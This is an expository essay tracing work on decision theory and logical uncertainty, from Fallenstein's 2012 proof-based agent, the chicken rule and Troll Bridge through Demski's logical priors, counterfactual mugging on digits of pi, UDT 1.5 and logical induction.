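This approach gives the natural answers in the 5-and-10 problem and a simple version of Newcomb's problem, because the proofs linking actions to payoffs are much shorter than the proof of what the agent does. It defines the values but, unlike Fallenstein's algorithm, has no procedure for choosing. Demski wondered whether stopping the analysis just before it reveals the agent's action would have good properties in general, and thought it might create other problems.

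### When the agent imagines only its own malfunction

An agent's estimate for an action can be misleading even when the action has a reasonable probability. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, so it would expect to pay a large sum to be reset. The agent needs to know what the action would achieve, but the estimate reflects what might cause the agent to take it.

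Fallenstein later found that the chicken rule can have a similar effect on proof-based agents. In one example, action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it gives the worst. PA is sound, so no such proof exists if the agent takes action 1. Action 1 is therefore the better choice, and an agent built to take it without deliberating gets the best outcome.

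The proof-based agent takes action 2. Like the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's paper, it goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one. It has no separate chicken step, but searching from the best outcome down has the same effect, as Benson-Tilsen found for similar agents. The proof that it goes wrong runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't". Then PA also proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
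2. PA can easily prove that action 2 gives the middling outcome, so the agent's search never gets as far as the worst one. The agent can therefore take action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best or the middling outcome.
3. Since action 1 can't have two outcomes, PA would then also prove that the agent doesn't take action 1.
4. So if PA proves the sentence in step 1, that sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

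PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. In effect, the agent can imagine taking action 1 only in worlds where the chicken rule makes it take that action because PA "proves" that it won't.

In Fallenstein's example, the agent would have done better with a different choice, unlike in a problem designed to punish whatever the agent does. The agent also has no sign that anything is wrong, because PA assigns exactly one outcome to each action, as it does when the reasoning works properly.

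*Troll Bridge*, Demski's 2019 account of results by Eisenstat, extends the problem to probabilities. An agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay put for 0. It follows the same rule as Fallenstein's agent. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses (the chicken rule), and otherwise it maximises expected utility. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.

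Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Maximising expected utility would then never lead it to cross, so if it crosses, the chicken rule must have made it cross, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross. It would do the same if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

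Fallenstein's 2012 agent would probably also refuse to cross, though this is an inference. Its probability function is computable, so a program U could check whether the chicken rule had fired. But the agent uses only the first 4^^^^4 theorems, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem in which "provable" means "provable within that limit". Such a version probably works, because the proof is short and the limit is vast. If it does, PA eliminates every logical world in which the agent crosses for a good reason. The chicken rule has fired in all the remaining worlds where the agent crosses, so it values crossing at −10.

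A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning might be sane. If the agent would cross only after proving that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove that, it should expect the bridge to blow up if it crosses. A reply compared this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it. That player has the order wrong, because the move looks mad only after the player has worked out where it leads. The reply is convincing, at least about how the agent should estimate the outcome of crossing. A probabilistic agent should be able to assign some probability to crossing for a good reason, and weigh that against the risk.

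The chicken rule is hard to give up because the original spurious proofs return without it. Demski also considered a stronger rule, under which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some threshold. This would prevent a policy from surviving in only a few worlds, but the troll can also blow up the bridge when the stronger rule is triggered.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggested that an agent's estimates of an action's consequences need not match what it can prove about that action. A proof that crossing is bad would then not settle the agent's choice, which blocks the argument. Fallenstein's model does not allow this mismatch, because if PA proves "if the agent crosses, U returns −10" well within the limit, the probability that U returns −10 given that the agent crosses is 1.

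### Conditioning on a false statement about oneself

Soares and Fallenstein saw a more general problem, which is that a deterministic program considers something logically impossible whenever it considers an output it will not produce. They asked which laws of logic fail in that case, and what the failure implies for other programs. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, they pointed out that some impossible suppositions still seem to have sensible consequences. We can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, and that picture would still make sense if someone proved that P ≠ NP. This can't be explained in formal logic, where a false premise implies every conclusion.

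The 2012 model does give an answer: keep whatever the first 4^^^^4 theorems establish and toss coins for the rest. Newcomb's problem shows what this means in practice. Suppose the predictor is a differently written program that always matches the agent's choice. If PA proves the match within the limit, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. If the proof comes too late, and no other theorem links the two programs, the agent treats the prediction as a coin toss that is independent of its choice. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000. (This example is not in the sources either, but follows from the definition of W.)

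The model also can't be used to work out what would happen if some other program behaved differently. Soares and Fallenstein considered a program that always outputs "Low" when "High" would earn more. A proof-based method may pick the wrong alternative for it, because PA can prove anything about outputs that the program never gives. Fallenstein's method would give "High" a probability of 0, which leaves its expected utility undefined. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because it protects only an agent that applies it to itself.

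Soares and Fallenstein thought a better theory of logical uncertainty might help with these questions, but they were not sure the questions were meaningful.

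## How did later work on logical uncertainty take up the open questions?

Kosoy credited Fallenstein in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, but the 2012 post otherwise had little visible influence. Fallenstein had more influence through later joint work, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Fallenstein and others there looked for a better prior than the uniform one, and some of them asked whether an agent should update on mathematics at all.

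### Building a theory one sentence at a time

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a different prior in the same year. The paper cites the article by Gaifman that had prompted Fallenstein's post, but not the post itself. Demski's process builds a random theory as follows:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with long sentences less likely than short ones.
2. If the sentence contradicts those accepted so far, discard it. Otherwise accept it.
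3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever accepts it. A theorem never contradicts anything already accepted, so the process eventually accepts it, and its probability is 1. The process can't reject both a sentence and its negation, so it eventually accepts one of them. The distribution is therefore coherent, meaning that it respects all logical relations. It also covers infinitely many sentences without the division by zero that rules out using an infinite set of coin tosses.

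Drawing sentences in a random order also softens one of the odder effects of Fallenstein's prior. When a sentence a implies ten otherwise unrelated sentences, the uniform prior gives a a probability of 1/1,025. Suppose Demski's process has already accepted the ten implications, and is equally likely to draw a, any of its ten consequences, or any of their negations. It accepts a if it draws a before "not a" and before the negation of any consequence. The chance of this works out at about 1 in 11. (This calculation is not in Demski's paper.)

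No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because there is no general test for consistency. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time, backtracks if it finds one, and allows more time with each new sample. The share of samples that contain a given sentence converges to the sentence's true probability. Fallenstein had no such convergence result for the uniform prior.

A UDT agent could not use the final values, however, because they rule out every policy but one, as they do under the uniform prior. The agent would have to stop the approximation early, and someone would have to choose when, just as Fallenstein had to choose a number of theorems.

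Demski's prior is also weak on generalisations. A reasoner using it would never become almost certain of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, however many even numbers it checked. "There is a counterexample" remains consistent with any number of successful checks, and the chance of drawing that sentence never falls below a fixed minimum. Coin tosses have the same weakness. In the example above, proving all ten consequences of a only returns a's probability to 1/2, and proving more would leave it there.

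No computable method can fully repair this. If the probability of a generalisation approaches 1 as the cases come in, it must equal 1 for a reasoner that accepts all the cases. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves every case of it, and the same goes for every true generalisation of this kind, so all of them would have probability 1. Their consequences would too, including statements of the form "there is an m such that for every n …". Generalisations over those statements would follow, and so on, until every truth of arithmetic had probability 1, and no program can converge to such a distribution.

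Demski considered a weaker requirement, that true generalisations get probability 1 if a program can check each of their individual cases. At a MIRI workshop in 2013, Will Sawin proved that any coherent distribution that meets this requirement, and that a program can approximate, gives probability 0 to some true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". An agent using such a distribution would be certain that this true statement is false, although the point of using probabilities was to let the agent be unsure of such statements.

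In 2014, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant changed the process so that it draws lists of sentences, which can be infinite. It feeds random bits to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and treats the output as a list. The process accepts the whole list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise rejects it. A short program can print an endless pattern of sentences, so the process can accept a whole pattern in one step.

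This distribution is still coherent and approximable, so Sawin's theorem applies to it as well. Its advantage lies in its approximations. An agent only ever reaches a finite stage, and convergence alone allows the approximations to be very poor at any such stage. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), the modified prior is an example of "inductive coherence", a stronger condition that also constrains the finite stages. Fallenstein co-authored the paper on this condition, which an earlier series of posts had called uniform coherence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, from that series, includes a theorem that any predictor satisfying the condition converges to a coherent distribution.

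### A bet on a digit of pi

An updateless agent still counts the tails branch after seeing the coin land heads. Should it also keep counting a branch it has proved mathematically impossible?

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov had argued that an agent should honour deals it would have made before learning a logical fact, at least when that fact is a digit of pi. Dai returned to the question on 21 March 2012 in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips learns that it controls the universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would be in control. Each could make 10^10 of its own favourite object or 10^20 of the other's. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over control. Dai asked whether the paperclip agent should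 honour that deal and, if so, whether it should also honour deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

A week later, and five months before Fallenstein's post, Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, reduced the problem to counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi as the coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the millionth digit is even, and if it is odd pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. (Demski's later retelling uses a binary digit.)

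Slepnev imagined that the agent can't calculate the digit but must write a successor program that can. The agent only has to decide whether the successor should pay when asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the two are equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent writes a successor that pays, although the successor will know, when it pays, that the digit is even. An agent that always does what it would have wanted its successor to do must therefore keep an unchanging "logical prior". It must pay even if "the digit is even" is as obvious to it as "2 + 2 = 4".

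Slepnev found this conclusion startling and called the post speculative. One commenter thought that a digit is different from a coin because the agent learns from a coin toss which of two possible branches it is in, but learns from a calculation that one of the branches doesn't exist. The difference is real, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the reasoning of the agent that writes the successor. The commenter later admitted to being confused about the problem.

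Fallenstein did not apply the 2012 agent to this bet, but we can infer from its definition what it would do. The theorem that gives the millionth digit of pi comes well within the first 4^^^^4 theorems, so every logical world in W has the correct parity. The result depends on how the predictor works out what the agent "would have done".

Suppose the world program calls the agent on the input "asked to pay". If the digit is odd, the agent knows that answering "pay" brings $10,000, so it answers "pay". If the digit is even, it refuses and loses nothing. In the test Nesov had in mind, the predictor alters the agent's code so that its parity calculation returns the wrong answer, then runs the altered copy. When the digit is odd, the copy takes it to be even and refuses, so the real agent gets nothing.

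If the digit is so distant that the theorems don't settle it, some of the remaining worlds have an odd digit and others an even one. The agent pays as long as it gives "odd" a probability above 1/101.

| | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit settled, predictor calls the agent | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Digit settled, predictor runs an altered copy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Digit not settled | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |

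Knowing the digit therefore hurts the agent only if the predictor runs an altered copy. The table supports a commenter under Nesov's post who doubted that there was any objective answer to what an agent would do if an odd digit were even, since the answer depends on the predictor's code.

The last row assumes that both parities are equally likely, following Fallenstein's "obvious assumption" about high digits of pi. The uniform prior doesn't guarantee this, because other sentences in S can make one parity more likely than the other.

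Even with a better prior, the agent would be updateless only about mathematics beyond its limit. That limit is an arbitrary number, but according to Slepnev's argument it should reflect what the agent's creators knew. The model also gives the agent no way to go past the limit when doing so would help, such as when someone offers it an ordinary bet on a distant digit.

### UDT 1.5

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013) describes Slepnev and Christiano's attempts to find an agent that pays in the mugging but calculates the digit when it faces an ordinary bet.

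They began with a distribution over consistent theories that Fallenstein and Christiano had devised earlier. The process starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms. If the theory already proves or refutes an axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, the process adds either the axiom or its negation at random. At the workshop they tried to allow inconsistent theories too, as long as the inconsistency had no short proof. The process could then get stuck, because both an axiom and its negation might lead to a short contradiction. Fallenstein's 2012 model doesn't have this problem, since it tests only complete worlds and never has to extend a partial one.

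The version they settled on, UDT 1.5, draws random proofs instead of random theories:

1. Take several theories with weights, such as PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". One of them is inconsistent, but its short proofs don't show this.
2. Draw random valid proofs from these theories, favouring short ones. Keep those that prove "if the agent runs program B, the utility is u" for some B and u.
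3. For each B, take the share of its proofs that give each value u as the probability of u, and compute the expected utility.
4. Run the best program and return its output.

Slepnev's algorithm handles the ordinary bet by choosing a program instead of an action, an idea taken from Dai. A program that calculates the digit and bets on the result should win under both theories, so it beats any fixed guess. In the mugging, the program that pays is worth more. Slepnev reported that the algorithm handles both cases "given a suitable prior". It needs only finitely many samples to reach any desired accuracy, while Fallenstein's agent has to go through every logical world.

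The preference for short proofs partly replaces the chicken rule. Slepnev reasoned that spurious proofs tend to be long because they first simulate the agent to establish which action it doesn't take. But in Slepnev's own 2012 example, a long calculation in the world program makes the genuine proof longer than the spurious one, which suggests that length doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

### Learning from one's own proofs

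In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski accepted Slepnev's conclusion that an agent should judge its policies by a prior formed without logical knowledge. Garrabrant had given Demski another reason to accept it. An agent that seems to have proved that the digit is even may be inside the predictor's simulation, where its calculations are rigged. It should therefore follow the policy it would have endorsed beforehand.

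Most of the time, though, no predictor is involved, and the agent should use what it has proved. Demski wanted a prior for which learning "PA proves x" would have the same effect as adding x to the agent's beliefs. The agent would then treat a proof from its own theorem prover exactly like one from another machine using the same logic.

The construction modifies Demski's 2012 process. It still draws random sentences and accepts those consistent with the ones already accepted, but it tests consistency in a logic called GLS. GLS takes into account only how "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences, and which sentences are about provability in PA. It includes the principle "if PA proves x, then x". A program can decide what follows in GLS, so the new prior, unlike the 2012 one, can be computed to any accuracy in a known amount of time.

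Demski proved that this prior respects all the relations of propositional logic and updates in the desired way. If the agent conditions on the fact that PA proves exactly one of several sentences is true, the probabilities of those sentences add up to 1. The weaker and more usual logic of provability, GL, would not have worked, because "PA proves x" and "not x" are consistent in it, so the agent could learn that PA proves x and still doubt x.

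Demski argued that the principle "if PA proves x, then x" is safe despite the problems with Löb's theorem, because it refers to proofs in PA, not in the agent's own stronger system. Similarly, one can safely assume that PA is consistent while reasoning about it.

A commenter asked why the agent should condition on the existence of a proof rather than on x itself. Demski replied that an updateless agent doesn't automatically trust what its future self will prove, and would rewrite itself to remove a rule requiring that trust.

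The theorem leaves much of the decision problem unsolved. Demski had not shown that the probabilities converge to a coherent distribution as the agent learns more theorems, and the prior is not uniformly coherent. A long, unsuccessful search for a proof should also make a sentence less likely, but Demski only sketched how to achieve this. The decision theory is a short outline in which the agent searches for the program with the highest expected utility. Demski did not prove that this agent would behave like an ordinary one when no predictor is involved.

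### Probabilities that improve with computation

Fallenstein's agent does all its theorem proving before it assigns any probabilities, but a real reasoner needs probabilities that improve as it works. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, treated how to assign such probabilities as one of the main unsolved problems.

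The agenda divides the problem in two. One part is to say what the "impossible possibilities" are. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that, for a limited reasoner, they can be any assignments of truth values that look consistent so far, with the reasoner discarding an assignment when it finds a contradiction. This is very close to the 2012 definition, except that the limit moves as the reasoner works. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since Fallenstein wrote the post and co-wrote the agenda.

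The other part is to find a good prior over these possibilities. Soares and Fallenstein thought that neither Demski's prior nor one by Christiano was fully satisfactory, partly because nobody knew which properties to require or which were achievable. In their next report, announced in January 2015 in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they still found "no satisfactory theory" of logical uncertainty. According to Eisenstat's *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* (2015), the report listed eight properties that a prior might have. In the online discussion of *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, one participant described these properties as a litmus test and expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together.

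By April 2016 the researchers could get two important properties, inductive coherence and the ability to learn from patterns without proof, separately but not together. MIRI argued that a reasoner who has seen that the known digits of pi are spread evenly should give roughly 10% probability to the claim that the 10^100th digit is a 7.

Fallenstein's prior can produce this 10%, but for the wrong reason. If PA has proved that the digit has exactly one of ten values, and we ignore all other sentences, ten equally likely worlds remain. The same count would also give a 10% chance of a 7 in a sequence where a third of the known digits were 7s.

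Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found an algorithm that combines the two properties. It treats probabilities as market prices. If a sentence has a probability of 50% on a given day, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents, and the share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Each day the algorithm learns more theorems and sets new prices. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

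Suppose the price of "the nth digit is a 7" stayed at 5 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who kept buying these shares would gain about 5 cents on each if a tenth of the digits were 7s. The criterion rules this out, so the price must move towards 10 cents unless some efficient strategy can predict the digits better. Similarly, if two sentences can't both be true but their prices add up to more than a dollar, a trader can profit by selling both. Prices therefore have to be consistent with many logical relations between sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them.

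The criterion also uses logical worlds. It values a trader's unsettled shares under every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with the theorems known so far. It puts no prior on these assignments, so there is no need to decide whether they are equally likely. Fallenstein was not one of the five authors, and this similarity is not evidence that the idea came from the 2012 post.

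The logical induction criterion guarantees only long-run behavior. A logical inductor may assign absurd probabilities for any finite number of days, and the criterion doesn't limit how wrong its estimate of a particular sentence can be on a particular day. Fallenstein's prior has no comparable guarantee, but it defines a single distribution that an agent can use to rank its policies.

### Deciding with a logical inductor

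A logical inductor seems a natural candidate for Dai's missing "mathematical intuition". It provides joint probabilities for mathematical statements, but a decision also requires knowing what would stay the same if the agent acted differently. Suppose I guess heads and a coin lands tails. If I had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But if I instead hold fixed the fact that my guess and the coin didn't match, I conclude that the coin would have landed heads. With a real coin, we know from cause and effect to hold the coin fixed. With mathematical facts, we have only the inductor's joint probabilities, which don't determine what to hold fixed.

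Slepnev's argument raises a further difficulty. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016) acknowledges that a sequence of ever more accurate distributions is not enough for bets on logical coins, which require an agent that doesn't update on logic. In 2017, Demski explored policy selection, in which the agent uses an early day's prices to choose a policy and later prices to carry it out. The early day plays the same role as Fallenstein's fixed number of theorems. Somebody has to choose it, and the agent is updateless only about information the market incorporates afterwards.

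A more ambitious plan used a "universal inductor", roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't produce the required ignorance about pi. The digits of pi form a very simple sequence because a short program can print them. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it is more complex. A powerful universal inductor that has been given the beginning of pi will therefore predict the later digits correctly, even if it has been given no facts about arithmetic. It gives almost no weight to the world in which the digit is different, so it has little reason to pay.

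*Doubts about Updatelessness* considers whether the calculation could be rigged in that other world, as Garrabrant had suggested, and finds universal inductors surprisingly hard to fool. Some suppositions may also make no sense. For example, if the agent's own algorithm relies on a standard theorem about matrices, there is no good way to say what the agent would do if the theorem were false. In August 2024, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* referred back to Nesov's version of the digit-of-pi puzzle. In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were still defending conditioning on a policy that the agent will not follow, the step on which Fallenstein's agent depends.
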